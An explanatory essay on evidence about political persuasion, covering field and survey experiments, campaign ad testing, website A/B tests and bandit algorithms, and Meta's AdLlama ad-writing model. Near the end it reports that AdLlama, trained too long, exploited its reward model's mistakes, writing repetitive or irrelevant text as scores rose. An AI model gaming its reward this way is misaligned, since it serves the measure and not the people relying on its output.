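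This is learning by trial within a single election, and Kalla and Broockman's summary for practitioners makes it sound very effective. In it, they credit the new targeting with an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race and 9.3 in another state's Senate race. They are more cautious in their research article. Nobody randomised the visits after the organisation changed its targets, so the researchers compared how opinions changed among people who had been visited and people who had not. The four estimates for president and Senate in the two states average about 0.9 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1 point. Kalla and Broockman warn that the apparent successes may be flukes.

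### One more advertisement

Campaign advertisements may have small average effects because they work very well on some people and backfire with others. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested this during the 2016 presidential race in *The small effects of political advertising are small*. In each of 29 weeks between March and November, they took a new sample of Americans and randomly assigned each person to watch either one or two current campaign advertisements or a car-insurance advertisement. Everyone then answered a short survey. The 59 experiments covered 49 campaign advertisements and 34,000 people.

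On average, an advertisement raised the rating of a candidate it promoted, or lowered the rating of one it attacked, by 0.049 points on a five-point scale. Voting intentions moved 0.7 percentage points in the intended direction, with a standard error of 0.7, so the effect could easily have been zero. Attacks worked about as well as promotion, and advertisements from outside groups did no better than those from candidates. Living in a battleground state made little difference, and independents were no easier to move than partisans. Democrats responded more to pro-Democratic advertisements than to pro-Republican ones, but Republicans showed no similar preference for their own party's advertisements.

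The largest weekly shift in the intended direction was 0.43 points in a candidate's rating, according to *Errata*, a later list of corrections that leaves the conclusions unchanged. The largest shift in the wrong direction, in early May, was nearly half a point. With samples of one or two thousand, chance will produce a few results like these. If journals had published only the significant results, readers would have seen one advertisement that worked and three that backfired, and could have invented a theory to explain the difference.

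Coppock and colleagues rule out the very large effects that some theories of persuasion predict, but their evidence on moderate differences between advertisements is less conclusive. They estimate that the true effects on voting intentions have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, nearly three times the average effect. This estimated variation may be mostly noise, since their test for any real variation falls just short of significance (p = 0.07). If it is real, a campaign that could identify its better advertisements in advance would benefit considerably.

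### What voters already know

Voters may resist persuasion because they are loyal to a party whatever they hear, or because they already know so much about the candidates that one more fact barely changes their opinion. In the second case, voters roughly follow Bayesian statistics, weighing new evidence against what they already know. Suppose a voter's opinion of a candidate is the average of n equally informative facts. A new fact that differs from that average by d moves her opinion by d/(n+1). Her opinion therefore moves a fifth of the way towards the new fact if she already knew four facts, but only a hundredth of the way if she knew 99.

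In *Voters can be persuaded to switch candidate support with new info*, Broockman and Kalla tested 291 messages in four survey experiments with 113,742 people during the 2020 presidential election. Messages were more persuasive when they were about a candidate people knew less about. Grossmann reports in *When Information About Candidates Persuades Voters*, an interview with Kalla, that specific information about Biden worked particularly well. Trump had been president for nearly four years, so voters had less to learn about him.

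The same idea would help explain why campaigns do better in primaries and in the early months of a race. It would also limit what a campaign can learn from early tests, because voters keep learning during the race, and a message that was new to them in June may be stale by October.

### Six weeks without political advertisements

Most experiments test the effect of adding a campaign message. Allcott and colleagues tested the effect of removing messages, working with Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram. They recruited 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For the six weeks before the 2020 election, Meta replaced all the political advertisements in some of these users' feeds with other advertisements. Facebook users in the comparison group saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week.

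Removing the ads had no detectable effect on what people knew about politics, how they felt about the other party, whether they trusted the election, what they thought of Trump or whether they voted. Participants knew their feeds might change, but not that the change would involve ads.

The result for votes is less clear than this list suggests. Most people saw advertisements from the party they already supported, so Allcott and colleagues could roughly estimate what each party gained from its own advertisements. On Facebook, the estimated gain was about 2.0 net votes per 100 of a party's users, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.2. A voter who switches from one candidate to the other counts as two net votes, so the central estimate is about one switch per 100 people. The interval includes zero, so the experiment cannot rule out no effect, but one switch per 100 would be enough to decide a close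 state.

It was also a test of what campaigns actually did on Facebook, which was mostly not persuasion. Of the presidential advertisements the comparison group saw there, 46% were requests for donations and only 26% were attempts to persuade. Undecided voters saw fewer political advertisements than people who had made up their minds.

### Why surveys show more than elections do

Many survey experiments on political messages report significant effects, while most field experiments on votes find none. Some of the difference arises because survey experiments often ask about issues, on which opinions may be easier to change than the choice between two candidates. The rest probably has several causes.

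People can scroll past a campaign advertisement on their phones, but survey participants have to watch it. More than nine in ten of the people Coppock and colleagues showed a campaign advertisement remembered seeing one. Inattention can't be the whole explanation, though, because canvassers had the attention of the people they talked to and still changed few votes.

Researchers also survey people within minutes of the message, while elections come weeks or months later. Kalla and Broockman found four studies that measured the same people twice, and in three of them researchers also tried the same kind of contact again near the election. The table shows the candidate's gain in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

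| Campaign | Early contact, measured soon | Same people, measured later | Contact near the election, measured soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislature | 3.0 (1.0) | −0.7 (2.1) | 1.6 (2.2) |
| Television, governor | 5.4 (1.7) | −0.2 (1.4) | 1.2 (1.8) |
| Canvassing, Ohio senator | 5.9 (2.4) | −0.2 (3.0) | −0.8 (2.1) |
| Canvassing, state legislature | 5.8 (2.4) | 1.9 (3.4) | Not tested |

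The effect of the television advertisements for the Texas governor Rick Perry disappeared within a week. The researchers who studied mail surveyed people about five days and about 65 days after it went out. In the last study in the table, about two thirds of the gain had disappeared when people were surveyed after the election.

Each later estimate is imprecise. Weighting the four studies by their precision gives an average early gain of 4.1 pp and an average later gain of −0.1 pp (95% interval about −2.2 to 1.9). So more than half of the early gain probably disappeared, and perhaps all of it. Some of the early gain may never have existed, because these are among the few studies in which early contact seemed to work, and early estimates that stand out tend to be inflated by chance. In another of Kalla and Broockman's experiments, canvassing in Ohio in late May and early June had no measurable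 effect, even immediately afterward.

Fading can't explain the last column of the table, because contact near the election seems to fail even when researchers measure its effect immediately. This may be because people are by then hearing both sides from the news and other campaigns. A simple version of this explanation, that voters have had so much campaign contact that one more makes no difference, fits the evidence less well. In an election-day survey by Kalla and Broockman, only 26% of voters recalled any in-person campaign contact, although 92% recalled television advertisements. Coppock and colleagues also found similar effects inside and outside battleground states, even though people in those states see far more advertising.

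Finally, survey respondents may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Somebody who is asked about Trump just after watching an attack on him can easily see the connection. Kalla and Broockman made the connection harder to see by separating the visit from the survey and asking dozens of other questions. None of these studies measured how much such guessing adds to the measured effects. It can't have added much to the average effect on voting intentions that Coppock and colleagues found, because that effect was so small.

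Together, these causes can shrink a respectable effect in a survey to one too small to detect in an election. Suppose an advertisement persuades 2% of the survey participants who watch it. If only a third of its real audience pays attention and a quarter of the effect lasts until election day, the gain is 0.17 percentage points. To detect that reliably, an experiment would need about 1.4 million people in each group, all of whom would have to report how they voted.

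### Small effects and close elections

This evidence may mean that voters in general elections are hard to persuade. *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2020) argues that studies probably overstate what campaigns achieve, partly because some test a single message without the distractions of a real election, or when people's party loyalties are not fully engaged. An older explanation for small effects was that rival campaigns cancel each other out. Kalla and Broockman reply that this can't explain the results of experiments on individuals, because an opponent doesn't know who is in the comparison group and so can't respond only to the people who got the message.

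Other researchers think that small effects matter a great deal when a campaign reaches millions of people. Their best evidence comes from television, which Kalla and Broockman's experiments hardly covered. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw studied American elections from 2000 to 2018, partly by comparing similar voters on either side of a border between television markets, who saw different amounts of advertising. They found that advertising affected results at every level, but much more in lower-level races than in presidential ones. According to HowStuffWorks' *Do Campaign TV Ads Really Change Voters' Minds?*, they estimate that showing 1,000 more advertisements than the opponent gains a candidate 0.2 percentage points of the vote. For comparison, Trump won Wisconsin in 2016 and Biden won it in 2020, each by about 0.7 points.

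Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018) also found that television advertising changes election results. Allcott and colleagues cite the 2018 paper's estimate of $170 per vote. In a state with three million voters, a margin of 0.7 points is 21,000 votes, which would cost about $3.6 million at that price. This holds only if the price stays the same as spending rises and the opponent doesn't respond by buying more advertisements. Spenkuch and Toniatti conclude that advertisements change which party's supporters turn out, while Sides and colleagues conclude that they mainly change minds. None of these researchers randomised the advertising, so their findings depend on the assumption that nothing else differed across the borders in a way that affected the vote.

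The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Kalla and Broockman mostly measured the effect of one additional contact, and they accept that many tiny effects could add up over a whole campaign. Coppock and colleagues describe the effects as small in their title, but say that candidates may be right to spend money on television because such effects could decide a close race. There is strong evidence that a single message does not convert large numbers of voters in a general election, but much weaker evidence that a campaign cannot win an extra half a percent of them.

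An effect of that size is valuable to a campaign but very hard to detect by trial. A campaign trailing by 0.7 points would draw level if 0.35% of voters switched to its side. Detecting a shift that small takes about 320,000 survey respondents in each group, whereas the final survey in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues had 27,608 Facebook users in total. Kalla and Broockman suggest that parties could instead randomise whole strategies by choosing at random which legislative districts to target. That would measure the combined effect of everything a campaign does, but each district would provide only one result per election.

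## How much does a campaign gain by testing its messages?

A campaign can make several advertisements, show each one to a few hundred or a few thousand survey respondents, and buy airtime only for the one that does best. It cannot survey 320,000 people per group for every advertisement, but it doesn't need to know exactly how many votes the best one will bring in, only that the others would bring in fewer.

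Testing messages is worth the money only if the advertisements differ in how well they persuade and nobody could pick out the better ones without a test. A campaign wastes its money on a survey if its advertisements all work equally well. If an experienced consultant can spot the best one by watching them, hiring her is probably cheaper than running the survey.

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 advertisements in 2016, but their results left it unclear whether advertisements differ much in effectiveness. Researchers have since analysed a far larger set of tests that campaigns paid for.

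### An archive of 617 advertisements

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) uses the archive of Swayable, a company that tests advertisements for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns in the United States. It analyses every Swayable test of a video meant to win votes for a candidate in the 2018 and 2020 elections, a total of 146 experiments on 617 advertisements from 51 campaigns, with about 500,000 respondents. Campaigns could not hold back disappointing results, so the archive doesn't have the gaps that make published experiments hard to interpret.

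In each experiment, Swayable recruited people online and randomly assigned them to watch either one of the campaign's advertisements or a public service announcement on a subject such as texting while driving. Participants then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers rescaled these ratings to run from 0 to 100 and treated one point as one percentage point. Converting the ratings into votes for or against gave similar results. According to *Deep data—and big money—are driving a new era in political advertising* (Lempinen, 2024), testing companies often deliver their results within 24 hours, so a campaign can use them almost at once.

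The table shows the effects on voting intentions, with 95% intervals in brackets. The spread is the standard deviation of the advertisements' true effects.

| Elections | Respondents per advertisement | Average effect | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, Congress and other races | 479 | 2.27 pp (1.60 to 2.94) | 1.42 pp (0.90 to 1.99) |
| 2020, below the presidency | 348 | 1.18 pp (0.86 to 1.51) | 0.47 pp (0.00 to 0.85) |
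| 2020, president | 717 | 0.85 pp (0.69 to 1.00) | 0.34 pp (0.14 to 0.50) |

The researchers estimated the spread by calculating how much the scores would differ through sampling error alone and attributing the rest to the advertisements. They found strong evidence of real differences between advertisements in 2018 and in the 2020 presidential race. In the other 2020 races, the evidence fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054).

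The differences between advertisements are small in percentage points but large relative to the average effect. The presidential spread of 0.34 percentage points is about a sixth of what Coppock, Hill and Vavreck had estimated for 2016, which suggests that most of the variation they saw was noise. Hewitt and colleagues put the ratio of spread to average effect at 0.51 across their data, so an advertisement one standard deviation above the average persuades about 50% more people than the average one.

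The archive has some weaknesses. Swayable generally kept no record of people who quit a survey partway through. In 22 surveys where its engineers could recover the numbers, about 4% of respondents left after watching their video, and the choice of video affected who finished in only one survey. In 2018, people who watched the public service announcement chose "no opinion" more often than other respondents, which may have distorted the average effects that year. But any distortion should have been the same for all the advertisements in a test, so it should not have changed the spread of effects among them.

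Four of the eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable, which benefits if campaigns believe testing works. The other four analysed the data under an agreement that let them publish whatever they found, and they filed their analysis plans in advance.

### Picking the best of ten

Suppose a presidential campaign makes ten advertisements like those in the archive, whose effects have a mean of 0.85 pp and a standard deviation, τ, of 0.34 pp. If the effects follow a bell curve, the best of the ten will be, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. A campaign that knew the true effects would therefore gain an average of 0.52 pp (1.54 × 0.34) over one that chose an advertisement at random.

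A real campaign sees only test scores, each of which combines a true effect with a sampling error. If each score has a standard error of SE, the expected gain from airing the advertisement with the best score is

gain = 1.54 × τ × √(τ²/(τ² + SE²))

The square root is the correlation between the scores and the true effects. It equals 1 when the test has no error and approaches zero as the error grows.

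If respondents say only yes or no to voting for the candidate, and they split about evenly, SE is 50/√n points for an advertisement that n people watch. The comparison group also has a sampling error, but it shifts all ten advertisements' scores by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which one the campaign chooses.

The presidential tests averaged 717 people per advertisement, which gives a standard error of 1.87 percentage points, more than five times the true spread. The correlation between scores and true effects is then only 0.18, and the campaign gains about 0.09 points. Its staff could easily believe they had gained much more, because the winning advertisement will typically score about 2.9 points above the average, almost entirely through luck. Of any two of the ten advertisements, the higher-scoring one is better only 56% of the time.

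With 20,000 people per advertisement, the standard error falls to 0.35 percentage points and the gain rises to about 0.36 points. The better of two advertisements then gets the higher score 74% of the time. At $2.50 a respondent, the price that practitioners gave Hewitt and colleagues, the small test costs about $18,000 and the large one $500,000, which is 28 times as much for four times the gain.

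A campaign can reduce the noise more cheaply by collecting background data on the respondents. Most of the variation in people's voting intentions has nothing to do with the advertisement they watched. A loyal Republican, for example, will almost certainly reject the Democrat whichever video they see. If respondents report their party, ideology and opinion of the president before watching, the analyst can use those answers to predict most of the variation in voting intentions, then compare the advertisements on the variation left over.

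Suppose such questions account for 80% of the variation. Each respondent is then worth five.

| People per advertisement | Background data | Cost of respondents | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 717 | No | $17,925 | 0.09 pp |
| 717 | Yes | $17,925 | 0.20 pp |
| 4,000 | Yes | $100,000 | 0.36 pp |
| 20,000 | No | $500,000 | 0.36 pp |
| Perfect knowledge | | | 0.52 pp |

The 80% figure is an assumption, but Swayable did ask such questions before showing the video in many of its 2020 surveys. Its presidential tests must also have been less noisy than the yes-or-no version, because with errors of 1.87 percentage points, a spread as small as 0.34 points would have been very hard to detect, even with 292 advertisements.

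A campaign could also test more advertisements. The best of twenty is about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so testing twenty instead of ten would raise the most the campaign could gain from 0.52 to 0.63 pp. At around $15,000 each, the ten extra advertisements would cost about $150,000 to make.

### Can experienced campaigners pick the winners?

Campaigns need to test messages because political professionals cannot reliably tell good ones from bad ones. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues in a survey experiment. They then asked 1,524 practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict the results.

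The practitioners and the public both predicted the messages' effects barely better than chance. The public overestimated the effects, but once the researchers allowed for that, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better. Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* reports that 65% of the practitioners had worked in politics for more than a decade and that 91% had helped to develop political messages. Yet those with long experience, and those who called themselves experts on the issue, did no better than the rest. This fits Kahneman and Klein's view that experience teaches little without clear feedback.

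The experiment may slightly understate the practitioners' skill. It collected 67,215 responses, or about 390 per message, so the measured effects are quite noisy, and even a forecaster who knew the true effects would have got some of the comparisons wrong. But the practitioners made 22,763 predictions, enough that a large advantage over the public should still have been detectable.

Experts have done better in other studies. In *Academics are more specific and practitioners more sensitive*, practitioners and academics both beat the public at forecasting how well interventions would improve democratic attitudes, and practitioners were better than academics at identifying the most effective ones. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics and behavioural science practitioners again beat laypeople at predicting the effects of seven messages, although every group overestimated them. Expert judgement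 is probably useful, then, but more so on some subjects than on others.

A test doesn't always beat weak judgement, however. The selection formula also works for a person's guesses if the square root is replaced by the correlation between the guesses and the true effects. A consultant whose guesses had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true effects would seem hardly better than chance, but she would gain the campaign as much as the yes-or-no test with 717 people per advertisement. Replacing her with a survey that small and crude would therefore not improve the campaign's choices on average.

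Only 53% of the practitioners in the study by Broockman and colleagues said they often used rigorous testing, according to Grow Progress' *How Well Do Political Practitioners Actually Persuade the Public?*. Grow Progress sells such tests, so it has an interest in the finding. Its suggestion that campaigns test a wide variety of messages, including some they expect to fail, is still good advice.

The formula shows why more varied advertisements could help. If the ten advertisements differed twice as much, with a spread of 0.68 pp and the same average, the small yes-or-no test would gain 0.36 pp instead of 0.09, as much as the campaign would get by spending $500,000 on respondents. Even a very good test gains little if all ten advertisements are variations on one idea. A few odd ideas may include something like the Michigan letter about the neighbours.

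### What testing is worth in votes

Hewitt and colleagues simulated a typical Senate campaign to find what share of its media budget it should spend on testing. They assumed that untested ads win votes at $200 each, as Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw estimated, and that the campaign spends the rest of the budget airing the ad that tested best. The best share was 10% to 13% when the spread of the ads' effects was 0.51 times their average, and zero when the ads hardly differed.

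A campaign with $1 million gained 1,581 votes by testing in these simulations, and one with $5 million gained 15,197. Without testing, they would have won about 5,000 and 25,000 votes, so the smaller campaign improved its result by about a third and the larger one by about 60%.

Rich campaigns gain more from testing because a test costs the same however much airtime the campaign then buys. Testing ten advertisements on 4,000 respondents each, with good background data, costs $100,000, and making the advertisements costs another $150,000. A campaign with $5 million still has $4.75 million for airtime, and its chosen advertisement works about 43% better than average. It wins roughly 9,000 more votes than if it had made a single advertisement and tested nothing. A campaign with $1 million would gain only about 400 votes from the same test, because the test and the advertisements would use up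 a quarter of its budget. It would do better to make fewer advertisements and test them on fewer people.

The gain of 9,000 votes is smaller than in the simulations mainly because the example uses the presidential figures, which give a ratio of 0.40. With a ratio of 0.51, the gain from the same test would be about 13,000 votes. The ratio for voting intentions was also 0.40 in the other 2020 races, so the published simulations may somewhat overstate the gain in elections like those of 2020.

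The uncertainty in the spread matters even more. If the true presidential spread is 0.14 pp, the bottom of its 95% interval, the gain in the example falls to about 1,000 votes. If it is 0.50 pp, the top of the interval, the gain rises to about 16,000. All these figures are for a typical campaign, and a gain of any of these sizes could decide a close race.

Broockman told Lempinen that campaigns can use testing to "easily double the effectiveness of their advertising spending", which is more than the gains in his own paper's simulations. With a ratio of 0.51, a campaign would have to choose perfectly among about 25 advertisements to find one twice as effective as the average, and it would still have to pay for making them. Testing could double the results of a campaign that would otherwise have aired one of its worst advertisements, but most campaigns should expect less.

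### From the survey to the election

All these calculations assume that every advertisement's effect shrinks in the same proportion outside the survey, so that one that was 50% better than average in the survey will still be 50% better on television. Everyone expects some shrinkage, and the simulations allow for it by starting from $200 per vote instead of the survey results. But Hewitt and colleagues say that, as far as they know, nobody has tested whether the shrinkage is proportional. To do so, researchers would have to measure the effects of many advertisements in the field, where even one is hard to measure.

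The assumption could easily fail. Suppose one advertisement persuades 1.2% of the people who watch it closely, and another persuades 0.9%. The first does better in the survey, where everyone has to watch. But if a third of viewers at home pay attention to the first and half pay attention to the second, the first persuades 0.40% of its audience and the second 0.45%, so the campaign has chosen the wrong one. The same could happen if people remember the second advertisement for longer.

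If the survey ranks advertisements imperfectly in this way, the campaign keeps only part of the gain. If the correlation between the advertisements' true effects in the survey and in the field were 0.5, the chosen advertisement's advantage would halve. The $5 million campaign in the example would then gain a little under 4,000 votes instead of 9,000. Its gain would fall by more than half because it would still have to pay the full cost of the test.

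The evidence is mixed on whether messages that do well in surveys also work in real campaigns. Hewitt and colleagues cite research in which messages that did better in surveys usually also did better at changing behaviour, and a review that found similar results in the laboratory and the field. However, Carnes and Henderson (2025) note in *Not Getting the Message on Climate?* that messages developed in survey experiments do not always persuade in real campaigns. Their three experiments, one of which used a large mailing by a group that promotes conservative solutions to climate change, suggest that inattention is a central obstacle.

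Some Democratic strategists make the same complaint about their party. Weekend Reading's *Bringing a Survey to a Gun Fight* objects that the usual combination of polling and randomised tests ignores how a message will reach people. In an interview with The New Republic, Anat Shenker-Osorio, co-founder of the Research Collaborative, criticises campaigns for choosing the advertisements that shift vote choice in tests, then spending their money on them in October, hoping that voters have started to pay attention.

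These critics are right that a survey measures persuasion only among people who are watching, but they have not shown that campaigns would do better without testing. A campaign could also measure attention, for example by putting the advertisements in a feed that respondents can scroll past, and choose the advertisement that does best on persuasion and attention together.

### What carries over to the next election

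A campaign could save a lot of money if its tests revealed general rules about what persuades people, because it could apply them at the next election without testing everything again. Hewitt and colleagues looked for such rules by having research assistants rate the advertisements on about 30 features, including whether the tone was positive, whether the advertisement stirred anger or enthusiasm, who delivered the message and how polished it looked. The list came from academic theories and from ideas that campaigners had raised with Swayable.

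The researchers made 39 comparisons across sets of elections, and only one showed an advertising feature with a statistically significant effect in the same direction in every set. "Pushy" advertisements, which told viewers bluntly what to think or do, improved opinions of the candidate in both sets of 2020 races, but their effect on voting intentions was not consistent. Advertisements that focused on issues did well in 2018 but, Lempinen reports, had lost that advantage by 2020 in both the presidential and the congressional races. Female messengers had a significant effect in the 2020 presidential race but not in the others.

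This was a demanding test, because a feature that added a little persuasion everywhere could easily be significant in one set of elections and not in another, especially in the 2020 races below the presidency, where the advertisements hardly differed. The raters also disagreed a good deal about subjective features such as pushiness. So the archive can't rule out weak general rules, but it makes strong ones unlikely, at least among the features that people had thought to look for. Together, the researchers' main features explained between none and about a third of the variation in effects on voting intentions, depending on the election. Explaining a third would be useful if the same features predicted success in the next election.

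Testing companies still offer general rules. In 2024 Blue Rose Research, which runs randomised tests for Democrats, told campaigns that purely negative advertisements against Trump didn't work and that contrasting the candidates mattered more. It also advised Future Forward, a large pro-Democratic spending group, to advertise late. A year later, Democratic National Committee officials were still angry about the lack of attacks, according to a press report quoted in Eschaton's *The Message Factory* (2025).

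Grow Progress' *Contrast, Don't Just Criticize* reports a separate experiment, for the 2026 midterms, that also favoured contrast. Two companies reaching the same conclusion in consecutive elections is some evidence that it holds more widely. But Hewitt and colleagues included contrast among the features they tested, and it didn't consistently predict success. Both companies also sell their advice, and Trump was at the centre of both elections.

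Campaigns can also fool themselves by looking for rules about particular groups of voters. In *Election ‘24 Stories That Win*, Bongardt describes tests of advertisements that either presented a positive future under Kamala Harris or criticised Trump. Neither approach had much effect overall, but Bongardt points to greater enthusiasm among women and Latino voters and a slight dip in Trump's favourability in Georgia. These differences may be real, but the estimate for a group that makes up a tenth of the sample has a standard error about three times as large as the full sample's. If a campaign looks at enough groups, one will usually seem to respond by chance.

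Within a single election, test results seem to last longer. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested seven of their 2016 advertisements at more than one point in the race and found similar effects each time. Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed experiments that tested advertisements about policies twice, six months apart. Those that did better the first time tended to do better the second time. A campaign that finds a good advertisement in September can therefore reasonably expect it to remain one of its better ones in October, unless the news or the opponent changes what voters are thinking about.

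Campaigns that test therefore mostly learn which of their current advertisements to air, and they must test again with new ones at the next election. The archive also gives them an estimate of how much advertisements differ in persuasiveness, which may remain useful in later elections. A campaign can use this estimate to decide how many advertisements to make and how many people to test them on, though it can't predict what the best one will look like.

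## What do advertisers and social-media platforms learn from constant testing?

A campaign that tests its advertisements in a survey still has to guess how they will do among people scrolling past them. Online advertisers can test on those people directly, and they do so constantly. In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) analysed 181,890 A/B tests that advertisers started on Meta's platforms within about twelve weeks of 2025.

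Advertisers get many attempts and quick results, which political campaigns mostly lack. But advertisers usually measure clicks rather than the sales they care about, and they often can't tell why one version did better than another.

### From assignment to decision

Suppose a campaign wants to know whether a new headline on its website would bring in more donors. Before testing it, the staff choose one measure, such as the share of visitors who donate, and calculate how many visitors the test needs.

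Software then assigns each visitor to the old headline or the new one. Meta's system, which resembles those of other large companies, gives each test its own random number and combines it with each user's identifier. It runs the result through a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number, and that number determines which version the user can see. A returning user stays in the same group. Because each test has a different random number, a person's group in one test is unrelated to her group in another, so thousands of tests can run at once.

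When enough visitors have come, the staff compare the two donation rates. They keep the new headline if it did better by more than chance would easily explain.

Many people don't wait that long. They check the results as they come in and stop as soon as the new version is ahead by a convincing margin. This can produce false winners, because the measured gap between two identical versions fluctuates as visitors arrive, and each look is another chance to catch it when it is large. With a 5% threshold and ten evenly spaced looks, two identical versions will appear to differ significantly at some point in about 19% of tests. Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018), in *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, found that about 73% of experimenters stopped a test just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence. They estimate that, in the affected tests, this raised the share of significant results that were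 false from 33% to 40%.

### Changing the split during the test

An ordinary A/B test also has a drawback, because half the visitors see the worse version until the test ends. If one headline gets clicks from 4% of visitors and the other from 3%, a test that splits 100,000 visitors equally gets 500 fewer clicks than showing everyone the better headline.

A bandit algorithm sends more visitors to whichever version is doing better, so fewer see the weaker ones. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown odds has to divide her coins between trying new machines and playing the best one so far.

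One common method, Thompson sampling, shows each version to a share of visitors equal to the probability that it is the best. Suppose 1,000 people have seen each headline, and the old one has 30 clicks and the new one 40. If the algorithm started by treating all click rates as equally likely, the probability that the new headline is better is about 89%, so about 89% of the next visitors will see it. The other 11% still see the old one, which protects against the "hot stove" effect. If the old headline's poor start was bad luck, their clicks will gradually reveal that, and the algorithm will show it to more visitors again.

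Bandits are most useful for getting as many clicks as possible during the test. They are less useful for finding out how much better one version is, because they soon stop collecting much data on the other. A careless analyst can also misread the results. If most people saw the old headline on Monday and the new one on Saturday, and visitors are more generous at weekends, the new headline's overall rate will look better than it should.

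A bandit also needs results quickly, so a campaign could use one to choose a headline for its donation page, but not a letter that raises turnout.

### What thousands of website tests found

Most website changes seem to achieve very little. Qubit (2017), a company that runs website tests for online shops, found that 90% of experiments changed revenue by less than 1.2% in either direction. The average effect was −0.2% for changing the buttons and −0.3% for rewording the site to be more suggestive.

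*False Discovery in A/B Testing* examines 4,964 effects from 2,766 experiments on a commercial testing platform and estimates that about 70% of the changes had no effect. This makes a significant result less trustworthy than it appears. At that rate, 700 of every 1,000 tests would compare versions that work equally well, and about 35 of those would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. If the tests also detected half of the 300 real differences, there would be 185 significant results, 19% of them false. The study estimates that between 18% and 25% of significant results are false.

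Most tests are also too small to find small improvements. The Meta tests that Burtch and colleagues studied averaged about 148,000 people each. With two versions and a click rate of about 3%, a test of that size can reliably detect only a relative increase of 8% or more.

Testing can still be profitable, and Qubit reports that its clients benefited overall, some of them greatly. A company that finds twenty real improvements of 0.5% each will be about 10% better off if the gains add up, and it can keep them for years. An election campaign has much less time to find small improvements and very little time to use them, because it closes soon after polling day.

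### A model trained on clicks

Most A/B tests only help an advertiser choose between existing versions of an ad. Meta has also used the results of past advertising to train a language model, AdLlama, to write new versions. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), who all work or used to work for Meta, describe the model and a large test of it in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*.

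AdLlama is part of a tool that suggests new wordings for an advertiser's text. The tool's first models learned by imitation. Meta trained a small version of Llama 2, a language model it released in 2023, on examples of rewritten advertisements. A larger language model wrote some of these examples, and human contractors wrote others for the second version, following instructions such as "paraphrase and shorten" or "make actionable". These models could produce text that looked like a good advertisement, but they had no information about which texts people clicked on.

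That information came from an older Meta feature that let advertisers submit several texts for the same advertisement. Because the picture, title and intended audience stayed the same, Jiang and colleagues could compare two texts by click rate and mark the one with the higher rate as better. They used only texts with at least 2,000 views, which left about 7 million pairs of human-written texts.

They then trained a reward model, which gives each text a score, r, and predicts the winner of a pair from the difference between the scores:

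probability that text 1 beats text 2 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, while a text that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the model to give high probabilities to the texts that won. Jiang and colleagues also trained a model to predict each text's click rate directly, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts.

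The finished reward model picked the winner in about 57% of pairs it had not seen before. This figure is low partly because click counts are noisy. With 2,000 views each, a text with a true click rate of 3.3% will beat one with a true rate of 3.0% only about 71% of the time, so even a model that always picked the text with the higher true rate would appear to be wrong about many pairs.

In the last step, Jiang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better attempts. The language model rewrote an advertisement, the reward model scored the result, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring texts more likely. It tried to maximise the average of

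r(x, y) − β × drift − α × length(y)

where x is the original advertisement and y is the rewritten one. Drift measures how far the model's choices of words have moved from those of the model it started as, and length is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the new text. The constants β and α determine how heavily each counts. Without a penalty for length, the model tended to write texts that were too long. The penalty for drift keeps it close to ordinary advertising language, where the reward model's scores are more likely to be reliable.

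These penalties did not completely solve the problem. If training went on long enough, the scores kept rising while the texts became repetitive or irrelevant, because the language model was learning to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking. Jiang and colleagues dealt with it by choosing a version of the language model from before the texts deteriorated, using a small number of human ratings and a second reward model trained on different data.

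### The ten-week test

Meta tested AdLlama on 34,849 American advertisers for ten weeks between February and April 2024. It randomly gave 17,217 of them AdLlama and the rest the newer imitation model. AdLlama raised advertisers' click rates by 6.7%, from roughly 3.1% to 3.3% (p = 0.0296). The standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain could be very small or twice the estimate. Without adjusting for advertisers' past click rates and other characteristics, the click rates were 3.44% with AdLlama and 3.04% with the imitation model, a relative difference of 13%.

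This is good evidence that a model can learn from people's behaviour to write text that gets more clicks. It doesn't show that AdLlama writes better advertisements than people do, because both groups of advertisers had a language model. Some of the gain may also come from the number of variations rather than better wording. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations, but not more advertisements. Meta's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, so giving it more to choose from could have increased clicks even if the average text was no better.

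AdLlama learned like a chess player who studies an archive of other people's games, rather than like a program that plays against itself. Jiang and colleagues trained it in a single round on past results, so it never adjusted its advertisements according to how many people clicked on them. They suggest repeating the process with the results of the advertisements it writes, which would let it discover styles that no human advertiser had tried.

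### Clicks and sales

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for sales, which are what most advertisers want. They used clicks because sales are so much rarer. Detecting a 6.7% lift in a click rate of 3.1% takes about 113,000 views per version. If 2% of the people who click buy something, detecting the same percentage lift in purchases takes about 5.8 million views per version. Among the tests Burtch and colleagues examined whose versions had matching settings, those aimed at purchases or similar actions had only about 23,000 views on average.

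More clicks don't necessarily mean more sales. If the extra people who click on AdLlama's advertisements buy half as often as the others, a 6.7% rise in clicks increases sales by about 3.4%. If they click only out of curiosity, sales don't increase.

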